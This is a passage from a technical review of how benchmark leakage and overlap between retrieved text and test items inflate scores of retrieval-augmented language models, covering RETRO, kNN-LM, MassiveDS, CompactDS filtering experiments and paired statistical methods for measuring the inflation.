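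Rewording the test questions is simpler, but it doesn't always work. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, rewording removed the gain from leaked MATH problems. But in *When Benchmarks Leak*, the contaminated Llama 3 scored 92.1% on the leaked MMLU questions and still scored 90.1% on paraphrases of them. The results may differ because MATH requires a written solution, whereas a model can answer MMLU's multiple-choice questions by recognising the right option.

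### A procedure for removing overlap

1. **Collect the test text.** Include questions, answer options, answers and complete test documents, from every split used in the evaluation. The *Olmo 3* developers searched for training splits as well, because they used some of them for testing.
2. **Choose the rule.** Decide whether source passages count as contamination, and test the matching rule on planted copies.
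3. **Exclude by origin.** Leave out crawls made after the benchmark's release where possible, other parts of the test documents, and known copies of them.
4. **Clean the corpus if necessary.** Do this before indexing if others will use the index, or if any part of the system will train on the corpus before the test.
5. **Retrieve more than needed.** Start with about 1,000 passages per query, and save their text, distances and document identifiers.
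6. **Filter everything the model will read or train on.** Compare it with all the test text, including the parts that the query leaves out. Remove short documents whole, and in long ones remove the adjacent passages too.
7. **Keep the k nearest clean passages.** If a query has fewer than k, repeat its search with a larger K.
8. **Inspect the final passages.** Have a person or a language-model judge look for reworded copies in a random sample, and return to step 2 if there are many.
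9. **Check the language model.** Run it without retrieval, and compare its CoDeC score with those of other models on the same benchmark. If the score stands out, use a model whose training data predates the benchmark.
10. **Publish the details.** Report the rule, K, k, and the number of passages removed and test items affected. Keep the unfiltered results so that others can apply a different rule without repeating the search.

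## Measuring how much a language-modelling gain depends on copying

When retrieval lowers a model's bits per byte, part of the gain may come from retrieved text that contains the words the model has to predict. For TTT-NN, the published results give only an upper limit on how much of the gain comes from near-exact copies. Researchers have measured the effect of overlap more directly for RETRO, the kNN-LM and retrieval in context. They agree that overlap matters a great deal but disagree about how much of the gain would remain without it. Most of these measurements date from 2021 to 2024 and used models that are small by current standards.

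### Scoring only the chunks with little overlap

In 2021, Borgeaud and colleagues proposed a measure that works with any language model. They split the test text into chunks of up to 64 tokens. For each chunk C, they fetch the 10 nearest neighbours in the training data, each up to 128 tokens long, and find the longest run of tokens that the chunk shares with any of them. If that run has s tokens and the chunk has m, the overlap is:

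r(C) = s / m

They then choose a limit α and compute bits per byte only over the chunks whose overlap is no higher:

bpb(α) = (total bits for chunks with r(C) ≤ α) / (total bytes in those chunks)

With α = 1, this is the ordinary score for the whole test. With a low α, it includes only chunks that share at most a short run of text with the training data.

For example, take five chunks of 64 tokens and 250 bytes each:

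| Chunk | Longest shared run | Overlap r | Bits without retrieval | Bits with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 tokens | 4.7% | 250 | 240 |
| 2 | 8 tokens | 12.5% | 240 | 225 |
| 3 | 16 tokens | 25% | 245 | 215 |
| 4 | 32 tokens | 50% | 230 | 160 |
| 5 | 64 tokens | 100% | 235 | 20 |

At α = 12.5%, only chunks 1 and 2 count. The score without retrieval is (250 + 240) / 500 = 0.980 bits per byte, and with retrieval it is (240 + 225) / 500 = 0.930. Raising the limit adds the other chunks one by one:

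| Limit α | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.980 | 0.930 | 5% |
| 25% | 0.980 | 0.907 | 7% |
| 50% | 0.965 | 0.840 | 13% |
| 100% | 0.960 | 0.688 | 28% |

Retrieval saves 340 bits in total, 215 of them on the copied chunk. It still helps on the chunks with little overlap, but by 5% instead of 28%.

The model without retrieval needs its own curve because overlapping chunks may be easier for it too. It may have memorised the copied text during training, or the text may be a standard notice that is easy to predict. If the score improves faster with α when the model uses retrieval than when it doesn't, that is evidence that retrieval benefits from leakage.

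Borgeaud and colleagues found this pattern on C4, a collection of web pages, and on WikiText-103. On Curation Corpus, a set of articles with summaries that has no overlap by design, retrieval lowered the score by about the same amount at every limit. RETRO beat the model without retrieval at every limit down to 12.5%, or 8 shared tokens in a row. Borgeaud and colleagues considered chunks within this limit free of local leakage and concluded that leakage explains only a modest fraction of RETRO's gains.

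They published the filtered scores only as curves, but their unfiltered scores allow a rough check. These are the results for their largest model, with 7.5 billion parameters:

| Test text | Overlap with the training data | Reduction in bits with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | Some articles almost complete | 66% |
| C4 web pages | Slight | 15% |
| Wikipedia articles from September 2021 | Almost none | 6% |
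| Curation Corpus summaries | Almost none | 4% |

The gain on WikiText-103 was about ten times as large as the gain on the September 2021 articles, although both are Wikipedia text. Copies probably explain most of that difference, so leakage accounts for a large share of the gain on WikiText-103. For example, for a WikiText-103 article about the actor Daniel Radcliffe, the search returned almost word-for-word copies of the second and third chunks.

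The 6% gain on the newer articles is better evidence that retrieval can help without a copy of the test document, although the test had only 23 articles. The figure for summaries is harder to interpret because a summary contains only information from its article. The model already has that article in its prompt, so retrieval has little to add.

Comparing gains at different index sizes can also help show how much of the gain depends on copying. If a test document has a single copy in the full index, a random half of the index has a 50% chance of containing it, so a gain that came entirely from such copies would be proportional to index size. On C4, the largest model got 58% of the full gain from an index of 900 billion tokens, about half the full size, and 25% from one of 180 billion tokens, about a tenth. Both figures are above proportional, which is consistent with much of the gain coming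 from rare texts, such as copies, and the rest from text that even a small index contains. But this comparison can't separate copies from other rare texts that were useful.

### Sorting single tokens by overlap

A chunk can stay within the 12.5% limit even if it is mostly copied, because r measures only the longest run of copied tokens. Suppose a 64-token chunk is a copy with every ninth token changed. 57 of its tokens are unchanged, but no run is longer than 8 tokens, so r is 12.5%.

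A single short run of shared tokens can account for a chunk's whole gain. In the five-chunk example, retrieval saves 15 bits on chunk 2, which shares a run of 8 tokens with a neighbour. If the run is a person's name and job title, retrieval might save 18 bits on those 8 tokens and add 3 bits on the other 56. The chunk filter would count this as a gain on text with little overlap, even though the whole gain came from the overlapping tokens.

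Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, therefore measured overlap for each token. They rebuilt a 425-million-parameter RETRO model and gave it two neighbours per chunk. They sorted the validation tokens by the length of the matching run ending at each token, counting only matches in the neighbours the model received when it predicted that token.

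For example, suppose a neighbour contains "dough ferments more slowly in the cold" and the test text reads "bakers say dough ferments more slowly overnight". Counting each word as one token, the sorting gives:

| Word to predict | bakers | say | dough | ferments | more | slowly | overnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the matching run | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

For each token, they compared the loss with retrieval to the loss of the same model with its retrieval layers switched off. Retrieval lowered the loss by 11% overall, by 42% on GitHub code and by 3% on Wikipedia. They then added up the changes for each run length:

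- On tokens with no match, retrieval helped with some and hurt with others, for a small net loss.
- On matching tokens, it gave a net gain at every run length, even a run of one.
- On tokens that ended a run of three or more, it hardly ever hurt.

Norlund and colleagues concluded that the gains came "almost exclusively" from copying. If a few shared tokens can lower the loss this much, a gain on chunks that share up to 8 consecutive tokens is weak evidence of anything more sophisticated than copying.

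An earlier experiment by Borgeaud and colleagues is consistent with copying. A 247-million-parameter RETRO model kept 22% of the gain from retrieval when it received only the neighbours, and 56% when it received only their continuations. If a neighbour is a copy, its continuation would contain the text to predict. However, the continuation of a related text that isn't a copy could also be more useful than the neighbour.

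#### Limits of the token test

The model was small, and its index held 52 billion tokens, about 2.5% the size of RETRO's. The index may have lacked many texts that would help without sharing words. Norlund and colleagues suspect that larger RETRO models improve mainly on non-overlapping tokens, but that retrieval would still help in the same way.

The comparison model is also imperfect because it was trained with retrieval. It may have learned to rely on the neighbours for facts, so switching retrieval off could make it weaker than an ordinary model and exaggerate the gain. This effect is probably small, since Borgeaud and colleagues found that RETRO without retrieval scored almost the same as a model trained without it. At about this size, both scored 0.92 bits per byte on C4.

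Whole duplicates probably had more influence. During validation, the search covered both the training and validation sets, excluding only text from the same document. The number of tokens jumps between overlapping runs of 64 and 65 tokens, which happens when an entire chunk and the one after it both have copies. Norlund and colleagues took this as a sign that such duplicates are common in their data. Duplicates increase the share of the gain that comes from overlapping tokens, so that share could be lower with a cleaner index. They don't explain why retrieval failed to help on tokens without a match.

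The sorting itself explains part of that result. Suppose the neighbours contain the word "refrigerator", and this raises its probability as the next word from 0.20 to 0.50. The probabilities must add up to 1, so those of all other words shrink to 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5% of their earlier values. Retrieval then lowers the loss by 1.32 bits if the next word is "refrigerator", and raises it by 0.68 bits if the next word is one that the neighbours don't contain.

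A model that uses its neighbours well will therefore tend to do worse on words they don't contain. A small net loss on those words could hide a real benefit, such as a better guess at a synonym. The category of matching tokens is also very broad, covering both common words such as "the" and facts the model correctly takes from a relevant article. The test shows that the gain came on words in the neighbours, but can't show whether those words came from a leaked copy.

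#### Searching by shared words

Some of the same researchers then tested whether more overlap would give a larger gain (Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues, 2023, *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*). Across chunks, the gain from retrieval had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the number of shared tokens and 0.33 with the similarity of the embeddings.

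They then replaced the embedding search with BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. They changed only the search and did not retrain the model:

| Search method | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 14.00 | 0.984 |
| Embeddings | 10.87 | 0.889 |
| Embeddings, with the top 1,000 reranked by BM25 | 10.46 | 0.875 |
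| BM25 | 8.95 | 0.817 |

BM25 increased the gain from 0.095 to 0.167 bits per byte. This is strong evidence that shared words matter, because the model stayed the same. But Doostmohammadi and colleagues did not remove near-copies from other documents, so BM25 may have found more leaked text, more useful phrases or both.

Only 22% of the top-four BM25 matches were among the embedding search's top 1,000 results. An evaluator who checks only embedding results for overlap may therefore underestimate how much matching text the index contains. A different search method could later find the missed text and raise the score.

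### Removing overlapping text from the index

Sorting chunks or tokens shows where a gain occurs, but not what the model would do without the overlapping text. Chunks with little overlap may also differ in other ways, such as covering rarer subjects. A more direct test is to remove the overlapping text from the index and score the model on the same test text again.

Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, did this for the kNN-LM. They tested it on WikiText-103 and on PG-19, a collection of books, and in both cases the datastore came from the model's own training data. They found every run of at least eight words that also occurred in the evaluation text, and removed a window of 200 tokens around each one. In this table, the last column compares gains in bits, not in perplexity:

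| Test text | No retrieval | Full datastore | Overlaps removed | Share of the gain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 18.65 | 16.12 | 18.05 | 22% |
| PG-19 | 50.95 | 43.93 | 44.97 | 84% |

The full datastore lowered perplexity by about 14% on both test sets. Removing the overlaps eliminated most of the gain on WikiText-103, but most of the gain on PG-19 remained. WikiText-103 contains a lot of duplicate text, while the books in PG-19 repeat one another much less. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the share of a kNN-LM's gain that depends on overlap will be the same on different test sets.

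The figure for WikiText-103 may also overstate the role of copying, because each 200-token window contains far more than the shared run, and some of the surrounding text may have helped the model too.

Part of the kNN-LM's gain may not require retrieval. The method uses an internal representation of the preceding words that differs from the one the model normally uses to predict the next word. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that combining predictions from both representations, without any search, recovered 55% of the gain. This is consistent with the 22% that remained on WikiText-103, because the two figures are not shares of one total. Either copying or the second representation may improve the model's prediction of the same token.

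#### MassiveDS

In 2024, Shao and colleagues repeated the comparison with a much larger index and with the retrieved text placed in the model's prompt. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on language modelling and Natural Questions with no filter, their standard filter, and a strict filter that removes any passage sharing a run of eight words with the test text.

For language modelling, retrieval helped most without a filter, less with the standard filter and least with the strict one. Shao and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes primarily from overlapping words. But retrieval still lowered perplexity under the strict filter. They attributed this remaining gain to passages with a similar meaning but little shared wording.

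They published this comparison as curves, but elsewhere they give exact scores for the standard filter, which removes passages that share a run of 32 tokens with the scored text. With that filter, retrieval still lowered perplexity from 4.09 to 3.50 on general web text and from 7.18 to 6.57 on scientific papers. Measured in bits, the reductions were about 11% and 5%.

The result under the strict filter doesn't settle the disagreement between Borgeaud's and Norlund's teams, because a passage can pass the filter while sharing several runs of up to seven words with the test text, and Norlund and colleagues found gains from much shorter runs. To test whether passages with a similar meaning help in some other way, an evaluator could apply the strict filter and break down the remaining gain by token.

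On Natural Questions, the choice of filter made little difference. Filtering slightly lowered scores with small indexes and slightly raised them with the largest. Under the standard filter, retrieval raised accuracy from 26.6% to 34.6%, and an index containing only Wikipedia did just as well.

Shao and colleagues suggest that their index contains few copies of Natural Questions. The filters may also have removed little because many of these questions are too short for the standard 13-word rule. According to one description, the filters compare documents with "the answer", which in this benchmark is often too short to share a run of eight words with a document. The scores changed, so the filters removed something, but the experiment is weak evidence that the index was clean.

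The contrast with language modelling makes sense even if both filters worked well. A model needs only a few words to answer a question, and a filter that removes long runs of matching text can leave those words in place. Fang and colleagues likewise found in 2025 that most of the gain on MMLU remained after filtering.

### Newer experiments

Later work has examined when a model learns to use its neighbours and what kind of index it needs. *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency* (2025) limited overlap during training instead of during the test. The researchers added RETRO's retrieval layers to a 345-million-parameter GPT model and trained several versions on the Pile. Each version received only neighbours that shared fewer than a set number of tokens with the 64-token input chunk, regardless of token order. At test time, all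 versions received their normal neighbours.

Versions limited to fewer than 32 shared tokens gained little from retrieval, and their perplexity stayed at about 10 or higher. Those with a higher limit eventually reached about 5.6. The models therefore needed training on neighbours with substantial overlap before they learned to use retrieved text.

The same versions also did better on Natural Questions, where the researchers gave them the passages that come with the dataset. Accuracy roughly doubled once a model had learned to use its neighbours. Training on neighbours with a lot of overlap thus seems to teach a skill that also helps a model find answers in legitimate evidence.

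Models also learned to use retrieval sooner when the researchers replaced some of the retrieved text with paraphrases of the input chunk, even where this added little overlap. The researchers write that counting shared words is "clearly not the full story". Their experiment doesn't show how much of the gain at test time came from copies, because they did not filter the test neighbours.

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained newer models with the OLMo-2 design, ranging from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They tested the models on nine question benchmarks, including Natural Questions, with retrieved passages in the prompt. Their main measure was the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which is closer to language modelling than accuracy is.

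They varied the size of the index and compared indexes of new text with indexes of text the model had already trained on. With familiar text, the larger models kept 72% to 92% of the gain they got from new text. Most of the benefit therefore came from having the information in the prompt, even if the model had seen it before. A model that has trained on a leaked page could still benefit from retrieving it.

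Their results on index size differ from RETRO's. With one token in the index for every model parameter, retrieval gave a median of 91% of the largest gain they observed, although some indexes were up to 20 times larger. If the gain had come from single copies of test items, an index with a twentieth of the text would have given about 5% of it, so rare copies are unlikely to explain most of the gain. Pages that many websites have copied could still contribute, because even a small index would probably contain a copy.

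### Is a short shared run leakage?

Borgeaud's and Norlund's teams disagree mostly about how to interpret short overlaps. In one of Borgeaud's examples, a Wikipedia article about the 2021 novel *Great Circle* mentions *Publishers Weekly*, a magazine that had reviewed the book. The retrieved text also named the magazine, which made the name much easier to predict. In an article about the Tokyo Paralympics, retrieval helped with the dates "25 August to 6 September 2020". Borgeaud's team presents both cases as the model extracting specific facts, while Norlund's analysis would count the same words as overlapping tokens.

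The model can copy the dates from an older article, just as a person looking them up would, and that article is a legitimate source for them. If this counted as leakage, retrieval could never fairly supply a name, number or date, since these have to match exactly.

Other short overlaps reflect common phrases rather than facts. In Drozdov and colleagues' experiment with books, the model had to complete a description of theatres "thronged from pit to gallery". Even with longer overlaps removed, the search found a different book containing "from stall to gallery". The match was a similar phrase that ended in the right word, not a leak of the test passage.

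The length of a run therefore doesn't show whether it is leakage. A court opinion may quote fifty words from a law that any lawyer could look up, while the key to a multiple-choice test leaks an answer with a single letter. It matters more whether the retrieved text derives from the test document. A copy of the test article with every ninth word changed derives from it, and an older article with the Paralympics dates does not, though the longest run each shares with the test article may be about the same length.

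An evaluator can apply this distinction by removing copies and edited versions of the test documents, identified by origin, date and wording, and then treating short overlaps in the remaining text as ordinary use of evidence. Borgeaud and colleagues' test on articles from September 2021 comes close to this, and its 6% gain is a more credible estimate of how much retrieval helps on new text than the 66% gain on WikiText-103.

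If a developer claims that a model draws conclusions from retrieved text instead of repeating it, gains from copying don't support the claim, even when the copying is legitimate. The relevant gain is on words that the neighbours don't contain, where Norlund and colleagues found a small net loss. This test is biased against retrieval, because raising the probability of words in the neighbours lowers the probability of other words. A fairer test would ask questions whose answers follow from the retrieved text but don't appear in it.

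## Measuring how much leakage raises scores on question benchmarks

An evaluator can measure how much leakage affects scores on a question benchmark by asking the same questions with different versions of the index.

### Four runs of the same test

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and a model gets these scores:

| Run | Text the search can return | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
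| No retrieval | None | 300 | 60% |
| Full index | Everything | 350 | 70% |
| Filtered index | Everything except passages that overlap with the questions | 335 | 67% |
| Control index | Everything except some equally relevant passages that don't overlap with the questions | 345 | 69% |

Retrieval adds 10 points, and 7 of them remain after filtering. The other 3 are not all due to leakage, because the filter also removes useful knowledge. For example, the teacher's page with the baker's question may also explain why yeast slows down in the cold, and a model could use that explanation without copying the answer.

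The control run estimates this loss by removing the same number of equally relevant passages while leaving the copies in place. The score falls by 1 point to 69, compared with 67 when the copies are removed, so leakage accounts for about 2 points, or a fifth of the total gain.

Equally relevant passages are hard to find. For each passage that the filter removes from a question's results, the evaluator can remove the non-overlapping passage with the closest similarity score. These matches will often be poor because copies usually have the highest scores, so matching on relevance ratings from a language model may work better.

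Removing random passages would not work as a control. In an index of a billion passages, the search would almost never have returned those passages, so removing them would not lower the score. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark for classifying library texts, used a random control for a similar problem. Deleting the words that name a text's category lowered the score by about 3.4 points, while deleting as many random words hardly changed it. The random control was informative there because the classifier would otherwise have read all the deleted words.

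The control can also understate the effect of lost knowledge, because removing a passage barely lowers the score if a copy with the answer is still in the prompt. An evaluator can check this by removing a further set of relevant passages from the filtered index and measuring how far the score falls below 67%.

Runs that measure the effect of leakage have to be identical except for the index. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) keeps the questions and prompt format fixed and changes only how much of a web index the search covers, including a run with no retrieval. By contrast, the largest MMLU gain that Fang and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B, from 71.6% to 82.1%, combines retrieval with majority voting over several answers. Voting alone raised the score to 75.3%, so retrieval and the techniques that depend on it added 6.8 of the 10.5 points.

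The comparison should also include every question. *Less LLM, More Documents* (2025) isolates the benefit of retrieval by looking at questions the model got wrong without it, which leaves out questions it got right without retrieval but wrong with it. If retrieval corrects 70 of the 200 wrong answers in the example but causes errors on 20 of the 300 questions answered correctly, it fixes 35% of the mistakes but raises the score by only 10 percentage points.

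### From leaked questions to points

A benchmark score is an average over questions, and leaked text normally affects only the questions it covers. Therefore:

inflation = (share of questions with leaked text) × (mean gain from that text on those questions)

If 14% of the questions have leaked and the leaked text raises accuracy on them from 65% to 85%, leakage inflates the overall score by 0.14 × 20 = 2.8 points. A model that would have answered 95% of the same questions correctly without the leak can gain at most 0.14 × 5 = 0.7 points. Leakage therefore tends to help weaker models more and can make the gap between two models look smaller than it is.

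An evaluator who can't do more runs can still calculate an upper limit on the inflation. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of test questions in training data, proposes an "Anti-Hack" score that counts every leaked question as wrong. In the example, this would deduct 0.14 × 85 = 11.9 points, more than four times the actual inflation, because it gives no credit for leaked questions that the model could have answered by itself.

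When test text leaks through retrieval, a run without the index gives a tighter limit on how much the leak raised the score. Of the 500 questions, 70 have leaked. Suppose the model gets 16 of these 70 wrong without retrieval but right with it. Leakage then added at most 16 / 500, or 3.2 percentage points, as long as clean passages would not have caused errors on questions the model gets right without retrieval.

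### Why the runs should be compared question by question

The effects are often small compared with the sampling error. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 500 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error of the score is about 2.2 points. The 3-point difference between the full and filtered runs has a standard error of about 2.9 points if the evaluator treats them as separate samples, so chance could easily explain it. Adding questions reduces the standard error only slowly. *RAGStress* (2026), which tests how models cope with corrupted documents, uses 700 questions and has a 95% confidence interval of ±3.7 points at 50% accuracy. That is precise enough for the effects of 10 to 71 points it studies, but not for an effect of 3 points.

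Both runs use the same questions, however, and most answers will be right in both or wrong in both. Only the others say anything about the filter. Let b be the number of questions that the model gets right only with the full index, and c the number it gets right only with the filtered one:

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If b = 20 and c = 5, the difference is still 3 points, but its standard error is only 1.0 point. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired comparison wherever practicable because it needs no extra data. Even so, 500 questions are barely enough for the comparison with the control. With b = 18 and c = 8, the difference is 2 points and the 95% confidence interval is about 0 to 4.

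Averaging several answers per question can also make the comparison much more precise, because language models often give different answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this run-to-run noise from the noise due to the choice of questions. In paired comparisons on Math-500, the run-to-run noise was typically more than twice as large as the noise from the choice of questions. For HumanEval, which has only 164 questions, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

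The noise to account for depends on the claim. An estimate of how much leakage inflated one published score covers only the questions in that benchmark, so only run-to-run noise matters. A claim that leakage usually adds 2 points to scores of this type must also account for noise from the choice of questions.

Leaked questions also come in groups. If one worksheet contains ten test questions, a filter that misses the worksheet leaves all ten in the index, and treating them as independent makes the standard error too small. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that accounts for these groups and compares more than two sets of results at once, which suits the four-run design.

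### MMLU and Math-500

Fang and colleagues pretrained five models with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters and let them retrieve from the datasets used for pretraining. Retrieval raised the smallest model's MMLU score from 48.7% to 60.6% and the largest model's from 76.3% to 81.9%. The gain in points shrank as the models improved, but at all five sizes retrieval reduced the number of wrong answers by about 23%.

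The 23% drop in wrong answers is too large to come entirely from the 14.1% of MMLU questions found in the data, if those questions were as hard as the rest. They would then have accounted for 14.1% of the wrong answers, so even if retrieval had corrected all of them, the number of wrong answers would have fallen by only 14.1%. More than a third of the gain must therefore have come from other questions, although some of those may have leaked in forms that the search for matching text missed.

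The detected leaks probably contributed much less than this limit, because filtering barely changed the MMLU scores, even though the filter dropped whole documents and so also removed some useful text. Fang and colleagues conclude that simple contamination does not explain the gains.

Filtering had a larger effect on Math-500, but retrieval still clearly helped. For Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval raised the unfiltered score from 48.7% to 56.8%, which is 16% fewer wrong answers. The limit doesn't help here because 32.0% of the problems were in the data, so copies could in principle account for the whole gain. The filtered run is the only evidence that copies didn't account for all of the gain in the models that Fang and colleagues pretrained. They published the filtered scores only as curves, without a control for lost knowledge.

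Another of their comparisons is harder to interpret. For the smallest model, they built one index from the exact text it had trained on and another from a random sample of the same datasets, equal in size:

| Index | MMLU | Math-500 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 59.0% | 32.0% | 35.5% |
| Exact training text | 58.6% | 26.8% | 33.9% |

They suggest that chance or contamination may explain the 5.2-point gap on Math-500. Chance is plausible because the gap is only 1.8 standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent samples. Contamination could have caused the gap if the random sample happened to contain more of the test problems, or if its copies were more useful because the model had not already trained on them. Counting the matches in each index would show whether the random sample contained more test problems, and comparing the two runs problem by problem would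 show more clearly whether chance could explain the gap.

Results for single subjects can also point to leaks. In high-school physics, the full index raised the smallest model's MMLU accuracy by 16.9 points, but an index about the size of its training data raised it by only 5.7. In the other nine subjects that gained most from retrieval, the gains from the two indexes differed by less than 5 points. A page of copied physics questions found only in the full index would produce this pattern, but so would a good physics textbook. Reading the passages retrieved for the questions whose answers changed would show which explanation is right.

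Even a small inflation can matter when researchers convert scores into another unit. Fang and colleagues estimate how many times as much pretraining compute a model would need to match, without retrieval, the score it gets with retrieval. Their estimate averages 4.86 over the five models and is 2.88 for the largest. If leakage had inflated the largest model's score with retrieval by 2 points, correcting for it would lower that model's estimate to about 1.7.

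### CompactDS

*Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* reports scores for eight single-source indexes before and after filtering. After filtering, scores fell slightly on MMLU, MMLU Pro and AGI Eval (questions from exams such as the SAT). They rose slightly on GPQA and clearly on MATH, though one would expect them to fall if the filter had removed helpful copies.

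The CompactDS developers suspect that GPQA and MATH differ because they require more reasoning, and that repeated text in the passages disrupts the reasoning the model writes before it answers. They also found that the model began to return blank answers on these two benchmarks when they put more than ten passages in the prompt, so retrieved text can evidently interfere with written reasoning.

But other explanations are possible. A copied problem may come with no solution or a wrong one, like the GSM8K records with deliberate mistakes. The model may also copy a correct answer in a format that the grading script rejects.

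The first check would be whether the improvement came from questions whose retrieved passages changed. If it came from other questions, the filter did not cause it. For the affected questions, an evaluator could then compare four kinds of passage:

- a copy of the problem alone
- a copy with a correct solution
- a copy with a wrong solution
- a related passage that doesn't repeat the problem

If repeated wording is the cause, accuracy should be lower with the copy of the problem alone than with the related passage. The effect should also shrink when the model answers without written reasoning.

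The developers also tested the same model with results from Google Search, and filtering made much more difference there:

| Benchmark | No retrieval | Google, unfiltered | Google, filtered | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.9% | 73.1% | 70.5% | 62% |
| MMLU Pro | 39.8% | 46.4% | 42.8% | 55% |
| GPQA | 29.9% | 33.3% | 31.9% | 41% |

The loss on GPQA is only about six questions, but the loss on MMLU is about 150 of the 5,700 sampled. The contrast with the CompactDS indexes may be partly due to how often these benchmarks appear in web search results. The filter for Google's results was also stricter. It removed any paragraph that shared 13 words in a row with a question, while the 70% Jaccard rule for the CompactDS indexes can miss short questions. The small effect on the CompactDS scores is therefore weak evidence that those indexes held few copies. But the stricter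 filter probably also removed more legitimate text, and without a control run it is unclear how much of the 62% was due to leakage.

### Questions newer than the index

Testing with new questions avoids the uncertainty about filters. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) used an index of other models' written-out reasoning on tens of thousands of older problems. The test questions were 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, released after other researchers had compiled the collections that the older problems came from. Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues also removed about 1.8% of the index with a 13-gram filter.

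| Text in the prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 78.3% | 53.3% |
| Reasoning by Gemini-2-thinking | 91.7% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Maths web pages (OpenWebMath) | 85.0% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Random text | 86.7% | 73.3% | 53.3% |

Copies of the test problems can't explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain of 26.7 points, or 16 problems, although some of the older problems may closely resemble the new ones. GPT-5 gained only three problems. This is good evidence that retrieval can improve mathematical reasoning without leaked questions, but it is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary web text, which lowered the scores of all three models.

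Because web text can lower scores, the score without retrieval can be a misleading baseline. Suppose clean passages lower a strong model's score by 2 points and leaked ones raise it by 3. Retrieval then adds only 1 point overall, and an evaluator may wrongly conclude that leakage added at most 1 point.

### Why a small drop doesn't prove a clean score

When filtering hardly changes a score, the filter may simply have missed most of the leaks. If the missed leaks help as much as the ones it catches, the drop will be:

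drop = (share of leaked questions that the filter fully cleans) × inflation

Filters may remove a high share of the copies that are close to the original wording, but the share can be tiny for reworded ones. When Spiesberger and colleagues combined all the standard filters they tested, the filters removed only 10.9% of the confirmed semantic duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6% of those for MBPP. If leakage had inflated a score by 3 points, removing 10.9% of the duplicates would lower it by only about 0.3 points.

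High recall on single passages can also be misleading, because one surviving copy is enough to reveal the answer. If a filter has a 73% chance of catching each copy, independently of the others, it will catch all three copies in a question's search results only 39% of the time (0.73³). Evaluators should therefore measure recall per question as well as per passage.

Alternatively, the model's weights may already hold the answer. Removing a retrieved copy then doesn't lower the score, and none of the four runs reveals the inflation.

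Some models have memorised test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each Math-500 problem, and the model completed more than half of them correctly. When given only 40% of the text, it still answered 41.2% of the problems correctly.

In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported more direct evidence. Its researchers let four base models keep writing after answering a question, and some reproduced other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of the OpenBookQA test and 80.1% of GSM8K. When the researchers counted the reproduced questions as wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The method counts only questions that a model writes out in full, so a low figure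 doesn't rule out contamination.

It is less clear how many copies a model must see in training to memorise an answer. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) planted copies of the MATH test set in pretraining data. Models with up to 344 million parameters stayed near their normal accuracy with 10 copies or fewer and improved sharply at about 100. Much larger models may need fewer copies. In a retrieval index, by contrast, a single copy can be enough to give the model the answer.

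### Is finding the source part of the skill?

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator knows which passages count as leaked, but this is disputed for SimpleQA. Annotators wrote its 4,326 questions, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and had to link each one to a web page that supported the answer (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the questions. An index that includes Wikipedia therefore contains most of the answers, which is how retrieval could raise Llama 3.1 8B's score from 1.5% to 74.0%.

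One view is that looking up a benchmark answer in Wikipedia is what retrieval is for. Someone who asks who won an award wants the right name, whether the system remembers it or looks it up. Wikipedia's editors did not take the fact from the benchmark, and the system still has to find the right page among hundreds of millions and read it correctly. The test can also reveal real differences between indexes. Fang and colleagues tried three versions of Wikipedia and got scores of 55.4%, 59.1% and 69.0%. The highest score came from a version they had extracted themselves, which did better partly because the other two often lacked tables and information boxes.

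The opposing view is that retrieving the source page defeats the purpose of the benchmark. Wei and colleagues designed SimpleQA to test whether models "know what they know", but with the source page in the prompt, it tests reading comprehension instead. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) describe a corrected version on which the best model scored 55.6 without tools. Performance was nearly perfect with tools, so they say that researchers should use it only to measure knowledge in the weights. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test, in which Wikipedia must support every answer. The test uses Wikipedia because models have probably trained on it, so it measures how well they recall what they have seen. It no longer measures recall if the search can return Wikipedia.

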